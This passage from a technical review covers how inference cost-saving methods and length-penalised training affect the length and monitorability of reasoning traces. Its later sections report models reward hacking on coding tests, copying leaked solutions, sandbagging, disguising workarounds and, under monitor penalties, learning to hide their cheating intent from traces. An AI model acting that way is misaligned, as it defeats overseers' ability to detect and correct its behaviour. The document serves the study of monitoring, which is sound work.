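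A model that has lost such passages often writes more. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) tested an eviction method called R-KV on competition mathematics. Average outputs grew by 38.8% on one 7-billion-parameter model, and by 79.0%, from 4,410 to 7,892 tokens, on an 8-billion-parameter one. In the second case, the operator would need 1.79 times the throughput to finish as many problems per hour. Throughput figures don't show this loss because they include the extra tokens as output. *AbridgeKV* (2026) uses a better measure, the time to finish a problem.

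Keeping every token at lower precision seems safer than evicting some. *Spend Bytes on Breadth* (Li, 2026) compared ways of using a fixed amount of cache memory on three reasoning models. Storing more tokens with fewer bits each beat eviction alone in 17 of 18 settings and gave shorter outputs. At the tightest budget, 91% of one model's attempts at AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, ran to the length limit under eviction. With more tokens at low precision, 40% still did, so lower precision doesn't fully make up for a cache that is too small.

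Compression takes computation as well. *KARA* (2026) found that on busy servers it can run so often that the overhead outweighs the gain.

### Sparse and linear attention

In sparse attention, each new token attends to only some of the earlier ones. This reduces the arithmetic and the amount of cache the chip must read. It saves memory only if the system deletes the other cache entries instead of keeping them for possible use by later tokens.

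Adding sparse attention to a trained model can lengthen its outputs, as eviction can. In *Lil*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on three small models and found outputs up to 90% longer than with full attention. They had capped outputs at twice the normal length, so the real increase may have been greater. In some traces, the model repeated earlier content as if to reconstruct what it had lost. In others, it reached the correct answer early but kept checking and lost track of having found it. Hu and colleagues wrote a program that stops the model when a standard file-compression algorithm shows that new text adds almost no information to the trace. The program removed up to 90% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

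Even claims that a method leaves the text unchanged need care. *Attention-Mass Condensation for Sparse Decoding* (2026) retracts the claim, made in an earlier version, that its sparse attention was lossless, and reports cases in which the method changed what the model wrote.

Sparse attention works better when the model is trained with it. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs, even though it has more active parameters. The saving in operations would be smaller for a trace of ordinary length, where attention accounts for less of the computation.

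DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash goes further by sharing cache entries between layers and storing them in 4 bits. The main part of its cache uses 890 bytes per token, so a 20,000-token trace needs about 18 megabytes, compared with 5.2 gigabytes for the example model in the previous section. The arithmetic per token rises by only a quarter between 4,000 and a million tokens of context. Readable reasoning can therefore become much cheaper to serve without becoming shorter. But there is no otherwise identical model with full attention, so nobody can say how the traces would have read without these changes.

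Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size table of numbers that each new token updates, so memory no longer grows with the length of the trace. Because the table can't hold every detail of a long text, most such models keep some ordinary attention layers. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Kimi Linear, from Moonshot AI, has three linear layers for each ordinary one. If the layers are otherwise alike, that removes about three quarters of the growing cache.

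The chip must still read and update the tables for every user. *SketchSSM* (2026) found that this took 42% to 75% of decoding time in three recent hybrid models at their largest batch sizes. Compressing the tables is risky. In *STEPQuant* (2026), storing a Kimi model's tables uniformly in 4 bits produced AIME traces averaging 63,400 tokens, close to the 65,536-token limit, with almost no correct answers. A method that better accounted for where errors do harm kept trace length and accuracy close to normal.

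### Fewer bits per number

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits. Quantizing the weights reduces the memory they take up and the time needed to read them. At 4 bits, the example model's weights would shrink from 64 to 16 gigabytes, which could nearly quadruple the speed for a single user. With 73 users and full traces, however, the weights are only 64 of the 447 gigabytes that the machine reads per pass, so the same change would reduce the data read by 11%. Storing the caches in 4 bits instead would reduce it by 64%. If the chip also calculates in low precision, the arithmetic becomes faster too.

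Moderate quantization seems to do little harm. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) recommends two settings as lossless: 8 bits for both the weights and the intermediate values, or 4 bits for the weights alone. It found larger losses on harder tasks and in models trained by reinforcement learning. "Lossless" here means that benchmark scores held up, which is a much weaker claim than the guarantee for speculative decoding.

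*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tested models below those levels. In the most extreme case, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 3-bit weights, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 85.6% to 47.0% and the average trace grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. Going from 16 bits to 3 could make each token at most 5.3 times cheaper, but the model wrote 4.5 times as many tokens and got fewer answers right, so each correct answer would cost about 50% more even in the best case. Another 3-bit method lengthened traces by only about a third, and a 14-billion-parameter model lost only four points of accuracy on average, so the damage depends heavily on the method and the size of the model.

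The content of the traces changed as well. In 52% of the small model's wrong answers, it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Lotfi and colleagues gave the original and quantized models the same text and compared the probabilities each assigned to the next word. The models agreed closely on mathematical symbols and differed most on words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", which tend to appear where the original model was already unsure. Making 50 such words less probable shortened traces by 12% to 23% and mostly preserved or improved accuracy. But expressions of doubt can be useful to someone reading a trace, and the study did not test whether having fewer of them makes traces harder to monitor.

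### Whether the reasoning still supports the answer

*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026) provides the closest evidence on oversight. The researchers had an uncompressed model write a full trace, compressed its cache, and then let the model write its final response. A language model judged whether the response's reasoning was correct and agreed with a human auditor on 94.6% of the cases they both assessed.

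With the full cache, Qwen3-8B solved 67.4% of the AIME problems, and 4.3% of its correct answers came with faulty reasoning. When the eviction method SnapKV kept only 256 tokens, accuracy fell to 50.0% and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning rose to 65.5%. Storing the whole cache at 2-bit precision left both figures almost unchanged, at 67.4% and 4.5%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, though, the 2-bit cache raised the faulty share from 42.3% to 55.5%.

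In these tests the trace was intact, but the explanation after it was wrong. A monitor reading the trace would have lost nothing, but a user who saw only the final response could have been badly misled. When the model instead had to write its trace with a compressed cache, SnapKV cut accuracy on the 2026 AIME problems from 56.7% to 26.7%, but none of the eight remaining correct answers had faulty reasoning. So few answers are weak evidence, but they suggest that heavy eviction during writing may mainly cause wrong answers, which are easier to notice.

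No published study appears to have measured how any of these approximate methods affects monitorability. Longer traces with more repetition might hide an important sentence or give a monitor more chances to find it. A direct test would run the original and compressed versions of a model on the same tasks, including some with an incentive to cheat, and compare how well the same monitor performs on each set of traces.

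## Choosing how long a model reasons, and paying for monitorability

However cheap each token becomes, somebody still has to settle how many of them a model writes. Developers settle part of this in training. Users and operators can also control it at run time, without changing the model's parameters, in four main ways:

| Control | What it relies on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | A person's guess about the task | Easy tasks get reasoning they don't need |
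| Token budget | A count of tokens | The limit cuts off reasoning that would have succeeded |
| Routing | The prompt, before any work | The prompt often doesn't show how hard the task is |
| Early stopping | Signs that the answer has settled | A wrong answer can look settled |

### Effort settings

An effort setting is a label, such as "low" or "high", that the user sends with the prompt. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) counts five or six settings for each of the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The labels don't correspond to fixed numbers of tokens, and developers implement them differently. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in their instructions. Moonshot AI penalized Kimi K3 during training for exceeding a token budget on each problem. Thinking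 Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with a numerical effort value and a penalty per token.

Sun and colleagues then ran eight models at different effort settings on four benchmarks: 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. More effort usually raised the average score. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna got 75.7% of its AIME attempts right at low effort and 96.7% at extra-high.

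But at high effort, the models also failed some tasks they had solved at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, this happened to all eight models between their lowest and highest settings. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. An average can hide such losses. Inkling solved 16 more GPQA questions at medium effort than at low, but it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low.

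These reversals are weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm, because each agent task ran only once per setting. If a model has an even chance of solving a task at either setting, it will succeed at low effort and fail at high effort a quarter of the time. Sun and colleagues checked this with published results for 113 other programming tasks, which had four runs per setting, and found reversals at rates comparable to chance. A user who pays for more effort can't count on keeping every earlier success, though the losses may be due to chance.

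The evidence that more effort raises cost is firmer. On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, Sun and colleagues found that the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though the extra effort could not have improved the result. In a more typical case, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high. Nearly half of the increase came from input tokens, because the model took 28.4 steps instead of 14.7 and reread the growing history at each one. In the data with repeated runs, cost rose with every increase in effort for all five models tested.

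Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money either. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 steps with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Running it without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much as running it at low effort.

Effort also affects how a model solves a task. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the code's history sometimes still contained the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read the solution in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of more reasoning came from copying. More effort may therefore produce more misbehaviour, as well as more text that a monitor can use to detect it.

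Whether extra reasoning is worth its cost depends largely on what limits the model. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis for large companies, found that GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, gaining between 1.9 and 11.5 points from the last increase alone. Qwen 3.8 Max did slightly worse at high effort than at medium, and it filled its context window in 65 runs. More reasoning also helps little when the main difficulty is visual perception. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to extra-high effort increased the cost nearly a hundredfold but raised accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, because the model kept missing the relevant parts of the image. *CaveBench* (2026), which asks about physical mechanisms in images, found that high effort raised the score of one of OpenAI's Sol models from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered a Gemini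 model's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

Longer reasoning also adds delay, which can cancel its benefit. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a test based on the video game League of Legends, GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort and 6 at high effort, where its response time was more than twice as long. Those numbers are too small to prove much, but the game continues while the model reasons, so a slower response can come too late.

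*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) found that more reasoning effort brought a large benefit at little extra cost. On 38 physics tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 12 times worse at low effort than at its default, and 2.9 times better at high effort. The median number of tokens rose from 2,800 to 5,100, but the cost per task rose only from 24 to 28 cents.

### Budgets and routing

A token budget sets a hard limit. The serving software for Qwen3, for instance, can interrupt the reasoning when the budget runs out and make the model answer. The difficulty is in choosing the number. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to work out how old a man named Allen would be in ten years. The answer is 109, and the model reasoned for 1,060 tokens. The researchers copied the trace at several points and made the model answer from each copy:

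| Tokens of reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 128 | 99 |
| 256 | 112 |
| 384 | 119 |
| 512 | 109 |
| 768 | 109 |
| 1,024 | 109 |

A budget of 512 tokens would have halved the cost and kept the right answer, but a budget of 256 would have given the wrong answer, 112. Nobody could have known this in advance, and the next problem may need 5,000 tokens.

A router is a program that estimates from the prompt how much reasoning a request needs. It sends simple requests to a cheaper model, or to a mode that answers directly, and harder ones to a reasoning model. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, describes many such systems. The prompt can be a poor guide, however. Sun and colleagues showed models only the task description and asked them to pick the lowest effort setting that would suffice. On the whole, the models did no better than random choice. A router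 trained on past results might do better, but it would still have to work from the prompt. Routing also affects oversight, because a direct answer comes with no reasoning trace for an overseer to read.

An operator can instead run each task at the lowest effort, check the result, and retry at the highest effort only if the check fails. Sun and colleagues tested this policy, which they call naïve laddering. Compared with always using the highest effort, it solved at least as many tasks, with median savings of 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench it saved money for four models but cost more for the other four, including 88% more for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

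The comparison favors laddering because it allows two attempts at a task, while the fixed setting allows one. With two attempts each on the 113 programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76.8% by laddering, at $3.80 per task, and 79.9% by using extra-high effort both times, at $6.04. Laddering was still much cheaper, but it no longer solved more tasks. It also needs a reliable way to check answers, which many uses lack.

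### Stopping once the answer has settled

Early stopping uses evidence from the trace, as the model writes it, to decide when to end the reasoning, and the possible savings look large. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured six models and found that 41% to 74% of their reasoning came after their accuracy peaked. By the end, accuracy had fallen 6 to 13 percentage points below that peak. A practical stopping rule should bring smaller gains, because the researchers could identify the peak only afterwards, and choosing the highest of many noisy measurements exaggerates the loss.

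One rule is to ask for a trial answer at intervals and stop when it no longer changes, but this can end the reasoning too early. In the problem about Allen's age, the first two trial answers were both 99, which is his present age, so a rule that stopped after two matching answers would have ended the trace at 128 tokens with the wrong result. Requiring more matches makes the rule safer but saves fewer tokens.

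The model's confidence in its answer has a similar weakness. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) points out that confidence can rise before a model has finished exploring or correcting itself. Its method looks for steps that only repeat established conclusions, then verifies that stopping is safe. Across five models and five benchmarks, it removed 26.2% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. It is also designed to leave a coherent argument behind, which most stopping methods are not.

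Other methods use a probe, a small classifier trained to make predictions from the network's internal activity. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained a probe to estimate whether an intermediate answer was correct, then stopped the trace when the estimate passed a threshold. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used probes to find the sentence at which a model commits to its answer. Using these probes to stop the trace early, with a cautious setting, saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy.

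Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to ask how much of a trace a model writes after it has already reached its answer. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions and compared three ways of finding the answer partway through a trace:

1. A probe predicted the model's final choice from its internal activity.
2. The researchers cut the trace short and made the model answer.
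3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, it had settled on.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the probe can predict the answer long before the reader can find it in the text. In one example, the question was what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual choice a probability of over 90% before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

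This was common on MMLU-Redux, a broad test that relies mainly on recall. On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as the probe could detect it. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the two rates, which is zero when they match. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227, respectively.

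Expressions of doubt seem to be at least partly genuine. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realization about half as often per step when the probe's confidence was high throughout. However, the researchers found no consistent link between when the text changed direction and when the probe's output did.

To save tokens, they stopped a trace once the probe's confidence passed a threshold. Their summary and their detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 give different figures:

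| Benchmark | Tokens saved, summary | Tokens saved, detailed result | Confidence threshold | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Up to 80% | 68% | 95% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond | Up to 30% | 50% | 80% | 97% |

The last two columns apply to the detailed results. The summary figures probably reflect different thresholds, since a lower threshold saves more tokens but risks more mistakes. The saving is larger on the easier benchmark in both sets of figures.

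These probes chose among only four possible answers. An agent writing a program has no fixed set of answers to choose from, so the savings may not carry over to the long tasks that cost the most. Customers of a closed model also can't install a probe, because only the provider has access to the model's internal activity. And because the method takes the probe's prediction as the answer, it can leave an overseer with a trace that stops before reaching a conclusion. But the probe can reveal that the model had already settled on an answer, which the text may not show. Boppana and colleagues recommend monitoring internal activity for this reason.

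### How OpenAI measured the effect of length

If much of a trace is performative, shortening it might seem harmless to oversight. OpenAI's study from December 2025, published as a paper under the title *Monitoring Monitorability*, suggests otherwise. It used 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three types:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something, for example by adding a hint to the prompt, and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the answer.
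- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list them, and the monitor must identify the steps that the model took.
- **Outcome-property.** The researchers can measure some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming test, and the monitor must predict it.

Some of the evaluations involve only harmless reasoning, while others test for flattery, bias, or misbehaviour such as lying. The score is g-mean squared, which combines the monitor's detection rate with how often it correctly clears innocent cases.

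Intervention tests need many runs because a change, such as a hint, may have no effect. OpenAI ran each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and originally kept every case where the change seemed to make the target behaviour more common. About half of the changes with no effect will pass that test by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, corrected this by using 18 runs from each group to decide whether the effect was clear and the other 12 to score the monitor. The correction explained why, in a test of deliberate underperformance, monitorability had appeared to fall late in one training run. The model was rarely underperforming by then, so the monitor had almost nothing to detect.

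OpenAI found that in almost every setting, monitors did much better with the reasoning trace than with only the actions and final output. They also did better when the model reasoned for longer. OpenAI varied the reasoning effort of the same models, so harder tasks producing longer traces can't fully explain the trend. One exception was Scruples, a test of whether reasoning about flattery is visible, where monitorability was very low. Reinforcement learning made little difference. In two large training runs, monitorability rose early and then stayed about the same, though OpenAI warns that much larger runs might reduce it.

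### A smaller model that reasons for longer

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its work without writing it down. OpenAI tested whether this makes larger models harder to monitor. It pretrained a series of models with amounts of computation that differed by up to a factor of about 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at many levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability between models that scored equally well on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and Codeforces programming problems.

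In general, a small model at high effort could match a larger model at low effort, and its traces were easier to monitor. Boppana and colleagues found a related pattern on MMLU-Redux. Their probes could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answers early in the trace, but for a 1.5-billion-parameter version the probes' accuracy started near chance.

The smaller model needs more inference compute to reach the same score as the large one, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax. With the same amount of compute, an operator could instead let the large model reason for longer and get a somewhat higher score than the small model's. OpenAI judged this loss of capability small and the gain in monitorability large.

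The result has some weaknesses. OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model didn't fit the trend. The capability tests also resembled the tasks used in training, so the smaller models might fall further behind on unfamiliar tasks.

### What the tax might cost

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a large model solves a problem with 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A smaller model costs a third as much per token but needs 5,000 tokens. If the trace is the only cost, then

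cost ratio = (5,000 / 1,000) × (1 / 3) ≈ 1.67

so the more readable option costs about 1.7 times as much. The ratio is sensitive to every assumption. In the table below, one unit is the price of one output token from the large model, and input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens from the same model, as they do for Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Hypothetical case | Large model | Small model | Ratio |
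|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 | 1,667 | 1.67 |
| Small model writes 10,000 tokens | 1,000 | 3,333 | 3.33 |
| Small model writes 3,000 tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Small model costs a fifth as much per token | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Both also read 10,000 input tokens | 3,000 | 2,333 | 0.78 |
| Large model reads 10,000 input tokens, small model 20,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1.00 |

The tax can disappear or become a saving when both models have a lot to read, as agents often do, because input is also cheaper for the small model. But a small model that takes more steps rereads its history more often, which can easily use up the saving, as the last row shows. Discounts on cached input also make reading a smaller part of the bill, which moves the ratio back towards 1.67. If the small model solves 80% of the problems and the large one 90%, the ratio per solved problem rises from 1.67 to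 about 1.9.

OpenAI's comparison leaves out waiting time, which can matter more than the price of the tokens. Sun and colleagues value a user's time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage, or about 0.93 cents a second. If the large model's output costs $40 per million tokens, its trace costs 4 cents and the small model's costs 6.7 cents. If both models write 60 tokens a second, the small model keeps the user waiting 67 seconds longer, worth 62 cents. Even if the small model writes three times as fast as the large one, the extra wait is 11 seconds, worth 10 cents. These amounts assume that the user does nothing else in the meantime, so the delay may cost nothing when an agent works overnight.

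### The earlier meaning of the tax

In March 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, used the term more broadly and applied it mainly to a choice made in training. The team used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable OpenAI model as it learned to write code. The model found two ways to pass tests without doing the work. A monitor that read both the traces and the actions caught 95% of these cases, while one that saw only the actions and outputs caught 60%.

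Since the monitor worked so well, a developer might want to penalize the model whenever the monitor finds an intention to cheat. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model. A little of this training made the model more capable and did not increase cheating. With further training, the model learned to keep its intention out of its traces but continued to cheat. They concluded that developers may have to leave the content of traces alone and give up whatever improvement the penalty would have brought. They mainly use "tax" to mean this lost improvement.

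Their introduction also lists more expensive inference as a possible form of the tax, so OpenAI's later usage narrowed the term more than it changed it. But the two forms arise at different times. Restraint in training results in a weaker model, and it is hard to tell how much weaker, because a model that has learned to hide its cheating can look like one that has improved. Running a smaller model for longer adds to the cost of every task. An operator could face both, or could pay for longer traces from a model whose developer had already trained them to look innocent, in which case the extra tokens might do very little for monitorability.

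### Whether the result holds for newer models

OpenAI has since applied the evaluations to several newer models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), longer traces are still generally easier to monitor. Astra's traces are less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, but the gap narrows as traces get longer.

Most of the overall decline comes from Astra writing less. At medium effort, its traces are much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, and it scores lower in almost every environment. An operator who keeps the setting at "medium" when switching models may therefore lose evidence without noticing. To keep as much evidence as before, the operator would have to compare trace lengths and perhaps choose a higher setting.

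More reasoning effort doesn't fix every monitorability problem. In two environments, one about destructive actions and one about patients' opinions in health questions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its traces were as long as Sol's. In the health questions, a patient's opinion could shift Astra's answer while its trace gave a reason that seemed unrelated to that opinion. On a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround in its short traces as ordinary code organization, while Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint. However, Astra's actions and final answers were easier to monitor than Sol's. In some environments this was because Astra openly cited the influence on its answer, and in one because it hid stolen data clumsily.

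No published study seems to have repeated the comparison between small and large models at equal capability with models as recent as Sol and Astra. These two are only a rough substitute because they differ in more than size. They cost about the same on Artificial Analysis' coding index, where Sol scores two points lower. If Sol's advantage in monitorability carries over to those tasks, an operator could get more readable reasoning by giving up those two points, without spending more money.

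But that operator might also be choosing a model that misbehaves more. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but the difference could also be at least partly because its traces contain less for the monitor to flag.

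## Training models to reason in fewer tokens

Developers can train a model to write shorter reasoning traces by making length part of the reward. Users then get shorter traces without choosing a budget, whereas effort settings, budgets and stopping rules work with the traces a model has already learned to write. The saving can be proportionally larger than the reduction in tokens, because a shorter trace takes up less memory for less time.

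### How training lengthens traces

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so it doesn't penalize length. A model that finds the answer in 500 tokens and then checks it six times gets the same reward as one that stops at 500. If the checking occasionally catches a mistake, the model that checks gets a slightly higher reward on average.

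Some of the growth may come from the training algorithm rather than from any benefit of reasoning for longer. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less probable. In a group with two correct and two incorrect answers, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each incorrect answer has an advantage of −1.

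GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this reduces the penalty per token for long incorrect answers. Each token carries a penalty of 1/500, or 0.002, in an incorrect answer of 500 tokens, but only 0.0002 in one of 5,000. Training therefore favours long answers among the incorrect ones and short answers among the correct ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and standard deviation, incorrect answers stopped getting longer during training and the model reasoned just as well.

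Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, think this explanation is too simple, because a longer answer also has more tokens over which the penalties add up. They point instead to the token that ends each answer. If the answer is incorrect, training makes that token less probable, so the next attempt is more likely to run on. They derived a similar result for PPO, an older algorithm in which a second network predicts the reward. Apart from error terms, the quantity that PPO tries to reduce is

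average loss ∝ −R / (T × (1 − λ))

Here T is the length, λ is a setting usually just below 1, and R is the final reward minus the prediction made just before it. For an incorrect answer, R is negative, so the loss is positive and shrinks as T grows. A model that can't find the answer can still reduce its loss by writing more. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, and its answers got longer as the loss fell.

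The effect varies in size and even in direction. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the bias is modest in GRPO but stronger in a related algorithm, GSPO, where correct answers dominate the updates and outputs tend to shrink. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shortened the traces almost to nothing, while a reward for good reasoning steps made them grow out of control unless the researchers included a length penalty.

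Incorrect answers tend to be longer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Fatemi and colleagues report that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. They take this as a sign that brevity and accuracy go together. But hard problems cause both long traces and mistakes, as *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes of its own puzzle tests, so such figures can't show that a shorter trace would have been right more often.

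### Three rewards that count tokens

The simplest design is a hard cutoff. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, discard everything after the first L tokens and then score what is left:

reward = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct final answer, otherwise 0

With L set to 4,000, a model that would have answered correctly at token 4,001 gets no reward. A correct answer of 3,900 tokens gets the same reward as one of 400, so the reward doesn't directly push the model to shorten traces that already fit. Hou and colleagues lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000, to give the model time to adapt.

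Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in the prompt, which lets the user choose it later. During training, the targets varied at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens. The reward is

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − α × |target − length|

with α = 0.0003. If the target is 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,500 earns 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. So does a correct answer of 500, which means the model learns to pad as well as to trim. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a ceiling:

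reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (α × (target − length) + 0.5), limited to between 0 and 1

Now the correct 500-token answer earns 0.65 and the 1,500-token one earns 0.35, which still beats being wrong.

Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, needed neither a limit nor a target. Their method compares each answer with the others that the model wrote for the same problem:

length term = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

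Training adds this term, multiplied by a weight, to the reward for correctness. Suppose a model writes four answers of 400, 800, 1,200 and 2,000 tokens. The range is 1,600 tokens, so the 800-token answer gets 0.5 − 400/1,600 = 0.25. With a weight of 1, the rewards are:

| Length | Length term if correct | Total if correct | Length term if incorrect | Total if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
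| 800 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

An incorrect answer never gets a positive length term, because otherwise an incorrect guess of 400 tokens would score 0.5, the same as a correct answer of 2,000 tokens. On a problem the model rarely solves, guessing immediately would then score higher than trying to solve it.

This safeguard can fail because training compares answers within a group. If all four answers are incorrect, their rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −0.5, which average −0.125. The three shorter answers score above average, so training reinforces them even though they are wrong. L1's first formula has a similar weakness, since an incorrect answer that hits a short target scores higher than an incorrect one that overshoots it. Applying the length term only to correct answers may be safer, and *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites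 earlier evidence that this makes training more stable.

### What the first methods saved

Hou and colleagues tested their staged cutoff on three models and four mathematics benchmarks, of which AIME had the longest traces:

| Model | Average tokens | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% | 29.4% → 27.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% | 40.3% → 36.5% |
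| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% | 78.8% → 72.5% |

The model in the first row used fewer tokens without losing accuracy, but it had never had reinforcement learning, which by itself tends to improve mathematics scores. DeepScaleR is the same model after another team had given it that training, and it lost accuracy when its traces were shortened. AIME accuracy suffered most in all three cases. QwQ-32B used 45% fewer tokens on AIME and made about 30% more mistakes. Its accuracy held up fairly well until its AIME traces had shrunk from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000, then dropped sharply.

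The models could still exceed the token limit used in training. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME after training with a final limit of 2,000. The training mostly removed hesitation and self-correction from its traces. Words for checking became slightly rarer, and words for calculation slightly more common.

L1 came within about 3% of the requested length on mathematics. Its accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the token budget doubled. At about 720 tokens, L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.0% for a similar-sized model without long reasoning. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a commercial model with both L1 rewards and budgets of up to 16,384 tokens.

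The Kimi Team introduced its length penalty only after an initial period of training without it, because the penalty could slow early learning. Its short-reasoning model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens, a strong result for January 2025, but the long-reasoning version scored 77.5%.

### Asking for brevity instead

A user can also ask for a shorter trace. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) told models to use at most five words per reasoning step and showed them a few handwritten examples. For a problem about how many of his 20 lollipops a boy gave away if he has 12 left, the whole trace is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

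On grade-school word problems, this cut GPT-4o's output from 205 tokens to 44, but accuracy fell from 95.4% to 91.1%, so the model made nearly twice as many mistakes. The best result was on sports questions, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output fell from 189 tokens to 14 and its accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.3%.

Much of the benefit depended on the examples. Without them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 65.5% of the word problems right, compared with 61.9% with no reasoning and 90.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Small models did badly even with examples, and the accuracy of one with 2.3 billion parameters fell from 77.7% with step-by-step reasoning to 50.9% with terse drafts. Xu and colleagues suspect that training data contains few such drafts and that models would do better if developers trained them on some. Their tests used easy tasks and models from 2024 that don't reason at length, so they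 are weak evidence about hard problems.

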